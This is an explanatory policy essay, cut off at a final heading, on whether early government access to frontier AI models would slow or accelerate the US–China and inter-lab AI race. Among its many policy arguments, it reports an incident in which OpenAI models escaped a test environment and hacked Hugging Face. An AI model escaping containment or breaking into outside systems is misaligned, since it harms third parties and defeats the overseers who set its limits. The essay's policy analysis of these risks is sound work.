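# Would telling security agencies early about frontier AI slow an AI race or speed it up?

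## What early visibility means and what US agencies can now see

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They also have internal models, which they have trained or are using but have not released. Early visibility means that security agencies learn what a lab's models can do before the lab releases them to the public. In 2026 the US government set up a voluntary system for this. People disagree about how it is likely to affect the AI race, in which labs or states move faster or take more risk because they fear losing to a rival.

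Suppose a lab finds that an internal model can do much of the lab's research, including proposing experiments, writing the code, interpreting the results and suggesting what to train next. The lab has no plan to release it. Its managers have a week to decide whether to tell the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks into foreign networks and protects American ones. If they don't, they alone decide how fast to proceed. If they do, officials gain time to help secure the model, speak to other labs and perhaps ask for a pause. But those officials may also want the model for their own work, or want the country to have the next one sooner.

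### Four forms of visibility

"Telling the NSA" could mean several things, and they differ in how much the agency has to take on trust.

| Form | What the lab provides | What the agency gains |
|---|---|---|
| Report | Written figures and findings, once or on a schedule | Knowledge that a capability exists, on the lab's word |
| Briefing | Staff who present the model and answer questions | The chance to probe the lab's account, though not to check it |
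| Testing | The model itself, for a limited time and purpose | Its own measurements of the capability |
| Standing access | Continuing use of the model | Repeated measurements, and a tool it can put to work |

*Under the Radar*, from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, proposes, among other measures, that labs report regularly, perhaps monthly, to the NSA, the Treasury and other offices. Labs would report how their best internal models score on benchmarks, how much computing power they use to run them, and what weaknesses they know of. Officials would then know how capable the most advanced models were, but they would not have a model they could use to find holes in American networks.

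In June 2026, OpenAI previewed its plans and the capabilities of its GPT-5.6 models for the government before launching them, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the US Commerce Department, is responsible for testing AI models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes agreements that give CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), access to major new models from OpenAI and Anthropic before and after release.

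The NSA has asked for more than seeing models before launch. "We want access to all the models," its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told an industry audience in August 2026, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. Kosiba did not name the companies in talks with the agency or say whether any had given it an unreleased system, so his remark is evidence of what the NSA wants but doesn't establish what it already has. Defense One pointed out that "access" could mean using a model through the company's own service, running a version inside a government environment, or receiving it for security tests of classified networks. A company can switch off its own service, and parts of the NSA temporarily lost access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 during that company's export-control dispute with the administration.

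Visibility in any of these forms is separate from the power to block a model. An agency can have alarming test results but no legal way to delay the model. A government can also restrict a model without a testing agreement, as the Commerce Department did in June 2026 by putting export controls on two Anthropic models.

An NSA analyst testing whether a model can break into a network may need the same access as an NSA operator who wants to break into one. The New York Times, as relayed by Defense One, reported that the NSA was already using versions of Mythos experimentally, to test the defenses of US military networks and to see how well it finds weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. A presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026, NSPM-11, directs national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. A lab that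 agrees to testing has not necessarily agreed to let an agency use the model in its own work, and whether the lab can allow one without the other depends on the terms of access.

### Two races, and what might slow

"The AI race" can mean a race between labs or between states. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others compete for customers, staff and the technical lead, mostly under one government. The United States and China compete for military and economic advantage, with no authority above them. The same measure may push these races in opposite directions. If the US government held back all American labs equally, each would have less reason to rush to beat the others, but that alone would give China's government no reason to wait. A shared government briefing might show one lab's managers how close their competitors are, which would intensify the domestic race without changing the international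 one.

It also matters which activity slows. Officials might delay a public release, halt a line of research (say, work on models that train their successors), or hold up the training of stronger models. A delayed release is by far the easiest to obtain, since the lab has a launch date and officials can ask for a later one. At the government's request, OpenAI at first offered GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, put the length of that stage at two weeks. Such a delay keeps a model from customers, including any attackers among them. The lab can still use the model internally and train the next one, and the delay might even free some computing power for that training. A delayed release would not affect the lab with the self-directed research model, which has no launch planned.

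### What Executive Order 14409 provides

Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, until President Trump rescinded it on January 20, 2025. CAISI's agreements with individual companies remained, but they were voluntary. The Congressional Research Service notes that they did not cover every frontier lab. They also did not provide for publishing test results. By June 2026, it was also in doubt whether CAISI would keep publishing its own findings. US Senator Budd (2026) wrote to two White House officials about reports that the administration had directed the office to stop.

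President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2, 2026. Most of the order is about defending computer networks. Section 3, which covers access to models, gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) sixty days to set up two things.

One part of the order calls for a classified set of benchmarks for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, and a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models cross it, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, is only consulted on setting up the system. The order thus moved the central judgment about a model from a civilian standards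 body to an intelligence agency, at least for hacking.

The other is a voluntary framework through which developers can

- ask the government whether a model under development counts as covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners"; and
- work with the government to choose the partners who get the model early.

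An earlier draft had allowed up to 90 days. The 30 days are counted back from the release to trusted partners, who may have the model for some time before the public does, so the government can first see the model more than a month before general release. Thirty days is a maximum, and the text does not entitle an agency to any minimum period.

Section 3 ends with a provision that nothing in it authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models. Critics reply that the arrangement still amounts to licensing, but as written, the order lets agencies see models without giving them power to block their development or release. De Mooy adds that the government has no statutory authority to make companies hand over their models unless it invokes the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president direct private industry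 for national defense.

Officials finished the framework by the August deadline, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The White House then declined to publish it. The order had classified the benchmarks but not the framework, and observers had expected to read it. Only participating companies would get the details, three people familiar with the discussions said in Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the companies at the August 4 White House meeting agreed to the arrangement. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed which models it covers among the things outsiders did not know.

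What is public about the framework's contents comes from Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which relied on unnamed people whom officials had briefed. The framework covers closed models, whose developers keep the underlying weights to themselves, that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. Neither of those last two conditions is clearly defined. Officials from several offices take part in the review. During it, the models are kept in high-security environments, with limits on which government employees may use them and detailed logs of who does. These are sensible precautions against theft and leaks. The order also leaves "use" and nondisclosure requirements to the framework, so an outsider cannot tell whether an agency that receives a model for testing may also use it against a foreign network.

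At the same meeting, officials reportedly encouraged companies to share models as close as possible to public release, rather than at an early stage. This makes sense for checking a product, because safeguards and behavior change until late in development. But it is a poor sign for anyone who hopes early visibility will give governments time to act, because the lab may have been using the model, or something like it, for months before the government first sees it.

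### What the order does not reach

The largest gap in what agencies can see is models that labs use only internally. The America First Policy Institute estimates that in early 2026 the best such models were about two months ahead of the best public ones. The lag can be longer. OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024 and released it four months later. The 30-day window depends on a planned release, so it never opens if a lab plans none. The order does let developers ask about models "under development", but the institute finds it unclear whether that involves any access or testing, or at what stage. It suggests counting any model that matches or beats the company's best on the classified benchmarks, even if it is unfinished. The institute also says that the government has no visibility into Safe Superintelligence, a company that an OpenAI co-founder started and that has never released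 a model.

An internal model can do harm outside the lab without being released. The law firm Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* describes an incident that OpenAI disclosed on July 21, 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research prototype had escaped a closed test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a widely used open-source AI platform. A review tied to a release date would have started for the prototype only if OpenAI had already planned to share it.

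The order's tests also measure only hacking ability, but the lab in the example has found a model that speeds up AI research. Such a model would probably be good at hacking too, since both draw on skill with code, but the NSA's threshold would detect its research ability only incidentally. OpenAI has proposed that a stronger CAISI should measure recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps build better AI, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026). The framework also leaves out open models and seems likely to leave out many companies with less advanced systems.

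A separate agreement in September 2026 does not fill these gaps. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, promised the White House internal controls and independent audits. President Trump called the promises "morally binding", but *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) reported no means of enforcing them. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reported that the companies accepted deadlines in December, including December 31 for forming a team to monitor model safety and hiring an outside auditor. The Director of National Intelligence chairs the task force that negotiated the deadlines, but the commitments assign monitoring to company staff, auditors and board members, and none of the deadlines is for a report to a security agency.

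So the order does not require the managers in the example to tell the NSA anything that week. They may ask whether their model is covered, but if they do not, the order gives the NSA no other way to find out.

### The main positions

Advocates of early warning argue that nobody outside a lab can organize a slowdown over a capability they have not heard of. A second group cares more about national strength than about a slowdown, and wants agencies to have the best models early to defend the country and stay ahead of China. Representative Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, expressed a similar view on early access in Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026).

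Opponents expect militarization, in which frontier AI is turned toward military and intelligence use and labs are treated as defense assets. This concern is close to the "securitisation" that RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* already detects. Many opponents also expect a security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes for its own safety make a rival feel less safe and respond in kind. Others worry mainly about power at home. They foresee soft nationalization, in which the state gains growing control over a lab's security, releases, customers or research while the lab stays in private hands, or even outright nationalization, meaning formal state ownership or takeover. Some, including De Mooy, accept government review in principle but want published thresholds, time limits and a right of appeal. Some also fear that labs will tell everyone less if they expect the state to step in.

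## The case for telling security agencies early

People who want AI development to slow down and people who want the United States to beat China often both argue that security agencies should learn about frontier AI early. Those who want a slowdown would then have the government pace the work or stop it, while those who want to beat China would have it guard the work and, in some versions, run it.

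### Seeing a model in time to slow it

AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) warns that the models labs keep to themselves could move further ahead of public ones. If a model can speed up AI research, a lab may gain more by using it than by selling it to competitors, who could use it to catch up. Labs therefore have the strongest reason to hide their most important models, which leaves policymakers "flying blind". The article recommends that the government require labs to disclose their most capable internal models, how they use them and how they protect them, and that CAISI test models earlier in their development.

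*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) bears on how early security agencies need to be told, because it examines what could leave governments unable to restrain AI by the time they want to. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, bases his answer on the difference between training a model and running it. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialized chips, which are hard to hide, but a few chips can run the finished model. The model is a file of roughly a terabyte that anyone with access can copy, and nobody knows how to prove to a rival government that every copy is gone. Barnett therefore wants governments to act before a lab trains a "catastrophically dangerous" model, meaning one that could cause a catastrophe directly or substantially help to build a model that could.

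By that definition, the lab's self-directed research model may already be catastrophically dangerous, and telling the NSA now would be late. The lab would have needed to tell officials months earlier, when its previous models were becoming good at research.

Barnett also doubts that anyone would recognize the right moment to step in. Developers cannot say exactly what a model will be able to do before they train it, and they have no agreed way to measure whether it could set off runaway progress. He concludes that governments should act early without waiting for a clear signal. But the same uncertainty weakens the case for some kinds of early disclosure. If benchmark scores translate poorly into risk, as Barnett says, NSA officials who received monthly scores might still not know when to step in. This is presumably why he asks for more than scores, with a minimum of mandatory reporting on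 capabilities, incidents and chip stockpiles, and protection for whistleblowers. He also suggests interviews with staff and permanent inspectors like those the Nuclear Regulatory Commission places at power plants.

### What happens when officials find out late

Two years before the current system existed, *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) described a scenario of late discovery. A lab's latest model makes its research ten times faster, where the previous one had made it two or three times faster. The safety team asks for a slowdown, but managers refuse because they think a less careful competitor will soon have the same capability. A few employees want to warn the government but don't know whom to call. If one does get through, the official who answers may not know where to send the report, and a senior official may not see why a model that is good at AI research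 is a security problem.

A warning can fail even after it reaches the government. Wasil and colleagues recommended regular interviews, perhaps monthly, with researchers at the leading three to five labs. They also wanted a staffed hotline, inspectors inside labs, written plans defining what should trigger a response, and drills. Executive Order 14110, then in force, left a large gap. It required developers to report the results of safety tests, but a lab that noticed a dangerous ability in some other way did not have to tell anyone.

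In the scenario, the government should halt the model's development, secure its weights and gather experts within 48 hours. Wasil and colleagues thought the United States would probably then nationalize AI development and seek a verifiable agreement with China. If it could not get one, it might run a national project while cutting China off from chips and research. They saw a significant risk that the two countries would end up racing too fast to learn how to make such systems safe. Their paper is a thought experiment and gives no odds, but this possible outcome is uncomfortable for advocates of restraint because the paper was written to prevent a loss of control.

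AI Frontiers gives a different reason not to wait, which is that a crisis produces bad rules. It cites the reactor accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986, after which public fear and strict regulation nearly stopped the United States from building nuclear plants. The comparison supports having rules ready in advance. It is weaker evidence for telling agencies early, because the US government already licensed and inspected nuclear plants in 1979 and the backlash still came.

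### Keeping the model from thieves

Early warning might also slow the race between states by making American models harder to steal. Labs' internal models are months ahead of their public ones, so stealing an internal model would let China catch up, and American labs would lose whatever time they had to be careful. AI Frontiers adds that China can build power plants and data centers faster, so a stolen model that automates research might even put it ahead.

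Labs have reasons to underspend on security. Strict security slows research and puts off some recruits, and a lab that accepts those drawbacks may lose ground to one that doesn't. The policy institute RAND has defined five levels of security for AI developers, the fifth of which should withstand attacks by the most capable states. Google claimed alignment with the second level in its documentation for its Gemini 2.5 model. Agencies that track foreign hackers could tell a lab who is trying to break in and how, or stage mock attacks on it. A government could also require the same precautions of every lab, so that none bears the drawbacks alone.

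Much of this help requires little access to the model. A report or briefing can tell an agency that the model exists, where the lab keeps it and who can reach it. The risk of theft is therefore a poor reason to give agencies standing access, and more access could increase that risk. AI Frontiers lists a leak from July 2025 in which a staffer at the Department of Government Efficiency accidentally exposed access to at least 52 internal models at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

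### One pace for every lab

A lab that slows down alone loses ground to the others. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, bases his case for government action mainly on this problem. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, he said that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He thought that labs could greatly reduce the danger if they had an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities and spent it on alignment. He proposed that each lab give outside evaluators the access an employee would have, that labs in democratic countries then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, and that their governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Companies would need government support for some of this because the law makes it hard for competitors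 to agree to slow down.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, followed in November with an outline for legislation. According to Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, labs would have to

- assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or begin using one internally, and disclose serious incidents;
- submit models to mandatory testing by government agencies or by organizations that the government licenses;
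- admit embedded evaluators with roughly an employee's access;
- observe a "speed limit" that prevents AI from improving itself without human involvement; and
- accept some control over how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

The government could block a model's release, training or internal use. The power to block internal use would cover the research model in the example, which the 2026 executive order does not. Amodei doubts that voluntary promises are enough, since "all it takes is the defection of one company" to endanger the public.

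The writer David Karpf objected to the September version. Amodei had compared his embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replied that bank supervisors have an effect only because serious government penalties back them. An evaluator who can watch a lab but can't punish it may restrain nobody. The blocking power in the November outline would largely meet this objection, but it is still a proposal, and bills in Congress that would create such a power have not passed. The objection fully applies to the current arrangement, in which agencies can examine some models with the labs' consent.

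Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) think a government could slow labs without seeing much of their work. In *How to pace the US frontier*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, they say that Washington could make American labs keep to a common pace today with almost no preparation. The crudest method would be to order labs to spend all their computing power on serving customers, leaving none for training. Someone would have to check that they complied, but nobody would need to understand the newest model.

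Governments need a closer view of what labs are doing to slow AI in more precise ways. They might require labs to devote 70% of their computing power to outside customers and 25% to safety research that they publish. Auditors inside the company would verify the shares, and tests of internal models would show whether the rule was working. Or governments might require labs to do their AI research with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. Governments can stop all AI development with only partial knowledge of it, but they need to know more to judge when a stop is worth the harm it causes, and to replace it with rules that labs and voters could accept for years.

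Amodei suggests that labs wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, ran this through the group's forecasting model, assuming generously that the rule began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement. The median delay was about two months for the full automation of AI research, and three and a half to five months for the automation of nearly all white-collar work. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait, which would delay the same milestones by about two and four weeks if the company kept it up. It has also put off training its next model by about six weeks, but in Lifland's model this adds a delay of only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime. The model is speculative and its results are very uncertain. The contrast between the estimates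 is more believable than the exact figures, and it suggests that pausing training does little if a lab can keep using its best internal model for research.

### Something to bring to Beijing

Lifland's larger disagreement with Amodei is about China. Amodei rejects a pause, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He would combine domestic rules with export controls on chips, tighter security, and a crackdown on distillation, in which one company trains its model on the outputs of another's. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead would last, so a purely domestic slowdown would have to end too soon. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to reach an agreement.

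Only governments can make such an agreement, so giving them early visibility serves a purpose that private auditors can't. Barnett suggests that the United States and China exchange the locations of large data centers and updates on their internal AI capabilities. Each would learn whether the other was approaching something dangerous, and regular exchanges might prepare them for inspections. He cites the START treaties, under which Washington and Moscow accepted intrusive checks on nuclear sites despite deep distrust. American officials can't share or vouch for information they don't have. The White House has taken a small step in this direction with an incident hotline to China, which Amodei welcomed. If US labs report an incident late, or never, American officials can't use the hotline to tell China about it in time.

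None of this is a reason for the official who sees the model to work for an intelligence agency. Amodei would use evaluators from independent groups such as METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and would send sensitive information to evaluators or regulators. Wasil and colleagues suggested the AI Safety Institute, which was CAISI's predecessor, or CISA. Barnett refers only to governments. An advocate of restraint could still argue for including the NSA because it can handle secrets, knows how foreign hackers work, and may know how far Chinese labs have got. Any decision to slow down would have to take those labs' progress into account. These are reasons for the agency to advise, which it could do without holding the model or being the first to hear about it.

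### Seeing a model in order to win

Advocates of winning an AI race have a reason to tell security agencies first, because they regard advanced AI as a weapon. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of their argument in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024. He expected superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, to compress decades of military research into a few years. He compared this to the 1991 Gulf War, in which a coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years destroyed much of the Iraqi army in 100 hours of ground fighting. He thought a lead of a year or two in superintelligence, or perhaps even a few months, could be as decisive.

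Aschenbrenner thought the most dangerous situation was a close race, in which each side fears that the other is about to win and neither dares to stop and check its systems. A country with a long lead could "cash in" part of it to make its models safe. If the United States is 24 months ahead and delays for six months to do this while China continues at the same speed, it is still 18 months ahead. If its lead is only two months, the same delay puts it four months behind. On this view, a country that wants time to be careful late in the race must first be fast and, above all, secure.

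If China can steal the leading American model whenever it likes, the United States has almost no lead, however quickly its labs work. Aschenbrenner therefore wanted the labs to tighten their security immediately, and wrote that they "have a duty to work with the intelligence community and the military".

Aschenbrenner had little hope for a treaty to hold back AI. He argued that arms control could work in the 1980s because each superpower kept thousands of warheads, so cheating would gain little. Holding back AI would be more like agreeing to have no nuclear weapons at all, because a secret program lasting a few months could be decisive. Advocates of restraint want an agreement so that neither side has to race, but he thought one would be possible only when one side was clearly winning. In his plan, once China could see that it was going to lose, the United States would offer to leave it alone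 and share the peaceful benefits of AI in return for limits on dangerous uses.

In April 2025, Harris and Harris (2025) proposed a national project in *America's Superintelligence Project*, drawing on a year of interviews with more than 100 people, including lab researchers, former special forces operators and intelligence professionals. They concluded that Chinese intelligence had almost certainly penetrated every American frontier lab. American agencies are not allowed to spy on American companies, so China's government might know more than Washington about what OpenAI was building, and a breakthrough at a US lab might strengthen China first. They argued that the US would have no lead to lose until it secured the labs.

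This is the most direct argument for early visibility that either camp offers, because it depends on the American government being the last to know. It is also hard to check, because most of the witnesses are anonymous and the authors blacked out some passages. The public cases they cite, such as that of a former Google engineer who passed trade secrets to Chinese firms, show that China tries to steal secrets and sometimes succeeds, but not that it has got into every lab.

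Harris and Harris wanted the country to prepare for a government-backed project, whether or not it launched one. The project would need a new data center with security built in from the start. Construction might have to begin within months, because guarded buildings and trustworthy components take years to supply. The project would also use new AI capabilities, as they arrived, to disrupt similar projects abroad. Harris and Harris acknowledged that superintelligence might be impossible to control, and said the project should keep assessing this as it decided what to build and when. But they said the need for control had to be balanced against the need for speed.

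Someone who takes loss of control seriously might still accept a faster national effort if, as Harris and Harris think, the race has begun and the United States cannot leave it. They point to Chinese infrastructure plans worth around a quarter of a trillion dollars, adjusted for purchasing power. If they are right, the race would continue without a national project, run by companies with poor security on hardware that a rival may have tampered with. A government project would at least have guards and a chain of command, which Harris and Harris would model on the one for nuclear weapons.

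The weak point in this argument is its assumption that the United States would use its lead to pause. Someone in Washington would have to decide that the country was far enough ahead to stop for six months, just when the temptation to continue was strongest. That person would need to know how far behind China was, which China would be trying to hide. Aschenbrenner's belief that a few months could be decisive makes stopping harder, because it is a reason to finish quickly as well as a reason to get ahead. The lead also may not grow. If China answers an American sprint with its own, the gap stays the same and both countries reach the dangerous stage sooner.

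### Restraint by threat

Aschenbrenner worried that a losing China might try to sabotage the winner. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, base a policy on that possibility. They expect a state to disable any rival project that seems close to dominance, because it has as much to fear from the rival succeeding as from the rival losing control of its AI. If both sides know this, neither tries for dominance. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. A state would start by spying on developers. It could then secretly corrupt a training run, openly attack a data center's power or cooling, and in the worst case bomb the data center.

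Hendrycks and colleagues reject both a voluntary moratorium and a bid for monopoly. They think a moratorium would fail because militaries want the abilities that would trigger it and because no one could verify it. They think a Manhattan Project for superintelligence would fail because satellites would spot it and China would not wait for it to finish. Their objection to a Manhattan Project applies directly to a secret or heavily guarded national effort like the one Harris and Harris describe.

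This kind of deterrence requires each government to see the other's AI projects, but on its face it doesn't require a government to see inside its own labs. The NSA would have to look at Chinese labs, which is its ordinary work, and Chinese intelligence would have to be able to look at American ones. Hendrycks and colleagues say a single unpatched flaw in an iPhone or in Slack, the workplace messaging service, is enough to spy on most AI companies. They want model weights kept from terrorists and rogue states, but they think espionage between the great powers helps keep the peace, as would inspections that each side could demand of the other. On this account, perfect secrecy at American labs could be dangerous, because a rival that can't tell what a data center is doing may assume the worst.

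A government has an indirect reason to know what its own labs are doing, although *Superintelligence Strategy* does not develop it. The theory treats states as the players, while the American projects belong to companies. Suppose China discovers that a US lab has begun fully automated AI research and threatens to attack unless the lab stops. Officials in Washington who have never heard of the project can't stop it or credibly deny it. They might also confuse sabotage with a technical fault. Early visibility would let the US government answer for what its companies do. For that purpose, it needs to know what projects exist and what they are for, and to have a way to halt them, but it doesn't need a copy of the model.

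Deterrence has the same timing problem as Barnett's plan. Large training runs are visible and easy to disrupt, but a finished model can run on a few chips almost anywhere. Hendrycks and colleagues calculate that automated research running only ten times faster would fit a decade of progress into a year. A rival would have to notice, decide and act early in that year, and correctly identify which data center to hit.

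### What each case assumes, and where they collide

Telling officials early leads to restraint only if they hear about a model before the lab finishes it or starts using it for research, understand what they hear, and are both able and willing to stop the work. Their willingness is the least supported of these assumptions. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves expect that officials in a tight race might accept a more than 10% risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind. An official with that attitude would treat news of a powerful internal model as a reason to go faster.

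Early visibility can produce a safe victory only if the labs can be secured, the lead grows once they are secure, the leader uses some of that lead to be cautious, and China accepts defeat without attacking. Aschenbrenner's view of the stakes is similar to that of Hendrycks and colleagues, but they reach opposite conclusions about whether China would accept defeat without attacking.

In the example of the self-directed research model, both camps would first want the government to help the lab secure the weights. *The Hidden AI Frontier* can therefore appeal to both, since it calls for oversight of internal models and presents that oversight as a way to win the race. After that, advocates of restraint would have the lab stop using the model for research and would hold the other labs to the same rule. Advocates of winning would keep the model working under tighter security, perhaps with government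 money and chips. Barnett would have officials tell China something about what American labs can do, while Harris and Harris would have them withhold that information and interfere with whatever China is building.

Each 60- or 90-day wait that Amodei proposes would use up some of the lead that Aschenbrenner wanted to save for the end. How much would depend on how China makes progress. Lifland and colleagues argue that a slower American frontier would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distill and less advanced research to steal. The United States could therefore pause and lose little of its lead if Chinese labs depend heavily on copying. But if they can advance just as fast without American models, each month of waiting would shrink the lead by almost a month, and officials who learn of a powerful internal model will have to choose between waiting, as Amodei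 proposes, and saving the lead, as Aschenbrenner wanted.

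## The case that early visibility would speed up the race

People who fear early visibility expect officials to speed up the race rather than slow it. Landau-Taylor (2025), in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, argues that activists who persuade the US government that AI is the key to humanity's future will not get a halt. He expects the government to "drive research and development for military purposes", as he thinks it has done with every powerful new technology for a hundred years. He doesn't list cases, and he was writing about lobbying rather than briefings to the NSA. But a briefing could have the same result in at least four ways. Officials may notice AI's power and overlook its danger. An agency may want to use the model it tests. A worried government can give labs things they can't easily buy. And a contest between companies may become one between states with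 armies.

### Officials may notice the power and miss the danger

In *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected*, Herd (2025) treats alerting officials to controllable artificial general intelligence (AGI) and alerting them to misaligned AGI as separate projects. AGI means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as a person, and misaligned AGI pursues goals its makers did not intend. Officials might learn that AGI would give great power to whoever controls it, and they might also learn that it could be misaligned and that nobody may be able to control it. Officials who believe only the first have a reason to build AGI before anyone else, while those who believe both have a reason to stop every lab, including American ones.

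A lab can demonstrate a model's power more easily than its danger. In the example, staff could let an NSA official watch the model design an experiment, run it and use the result to improve the next model. The danger lies mostly in what that next model might do, so staff would have to persuade the official by argument. Some concrete evidence of danger now exists, such as the hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, but an official could also take that incident as proof of how well the models hack. The benchmarks under Executive Order 14409 skew the evidence further toward power, since they cover only hacking.

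Some entrepreneurs heard both messages and started AI companies. Landau-Taylor recounts that Peter Thiel, DeepMind's first investor, met its founder at an event held by an institute that warned about superintelligence, and that similar warnings inspired the founders of OpenAI. In 2013, Landau-Taylor asked two leaders of the movement behind these warnings whether raising awareness might speed up the research they feared. He reports that both said it might, and that neither argued the benefits would outweigh the harm. Unlike entrepreneurs, however, governments can forbid a technology as well as build it.

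US officials have tended to discuss AI as a contest with a foreign rival. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* cites Axios reporters who wrote in January 2025 that all their background conversations with President Biden's senior team "came back to China". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes a speech in Paris in which Vice President Vance presented American leadership as the protection against "weaponized AI". Singh (2026), in *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point*, notes that a Pentagon memorandum of January 9, 2026 mentions "the AI arms race" in a passage on system architecture, as something its readers would take for granted. Officials who think this way may well hear a warning about AI as a warning about China. But if they already believe in the race, they would also learn less from a briefing.

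People in defense are also aware of the danger. Tucker (2026) reported in August, in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, that the White House and AI companies were secretly working on safety measures. Zweibelson (2026) wrote in *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, published in a Marine Corps University Press series, that conventional military frameworks could not contain AGI.

In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, the critic Gary Marcus suggests that warnings about imminent AGI helped make the Pentagon so aggressive in its dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models. This is a guess about motives, which he hedges with "perhaps". He also thought the warnings oversold the technology, a view that AI's progress has since made outdated. But his account of how officials react does not depend on the warnings being exaggerated, because a government would want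 a powerful model at least as much as an overrated one.

A briefing would speed up the race in this way only if it raised officials' estimate of AI's power more than it raised their estimate of the danger, and if those officials could affect the pace. A lab has some influence over what they conclude, since it can present the safety tests its models failed as well as its best results.

### A tester may become a user

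When a model scores high on a hacking test, the NSA learns that criminals or foreign spies could use the model, and that its own hackers could too. The agency has reportedly been trying out Mythos for defense and offense. Ondrejka (2026), in *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It*, welcomes the president's June memorandum and wants network defenders to have the most capable models.

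Use of a model speeds up the race only if it changes what labs build next. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) describes a similar effect with military AI in Ukraine. Armies there prove systems in combat rather than on test ranges, which gives every rival less time to plan. Success also creates demand that accelerates arms racing between great powers. Hacking differs because a successful operation usually stays secret, so foreign governments may not see what worked. The demand would come mainly from the agency that ran the operation and from officials who read its reports.

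A software flaw is useful to a spy only until someone fixes it. An agency that relies on a model to find flaws therefore gains from having the model before the public does, and from having a better one by the time others catch up. It might ask a lab to delay a release and also to hurry the next training run. Early visibility could then speed up AI development while delaying public releases, so release dates alone would be a misleading measure of its effect.

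More than the other three, this effect depends on the terms of access. An agency that receives only a written report has no model to use. If CAISI ran the tests and passed on only the scores, the NSA would still learn that the model was good at hacking, but it would have to ask for the model separately. The agency's business would also have to matter to the lab, which is doubtful for a company with customers all over the world. The agency could probably speed up the race more by telling the White House that the country needs the next model soon.

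### What a worried government can add

Money may be the least important thing a government could offer. *Please don't win the AI race* puts AI companies' spending at hundreds of billions of dollars a year and describes the US government as "adding its own weight" to that. But a government can also do things that a company can do only slowly or not at all, such as giving a lab priority for chips and electrical equipment, removing obstacles to building power lines, and combining the computing power of several labs. If three labs with equal computing power trained one model together, they would have three times as much as each has alone.

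*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2024 recommendation by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, for a program like the Manhattan Project to race to AGI. An agency's report that a lab was months from automating its own research would give supporters of such a program their best evidence.

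The program might not be faster, though, because it would need strict security, which slows research. A government can also take resources away from labs. In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that the Trump administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. A lab that can sell to fewer customers has less money for its next training run.

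State support would speed up a lab only if it supplied something scarce and saved more time than government procedures took up. Early visibility would be the cause only if the government would not have given that support anyway. An administration that has already promised to win the AI race may not need a briefing to approve a power plant, but it might need one to take chips from other industries or merge competing labs.

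### From companies to states

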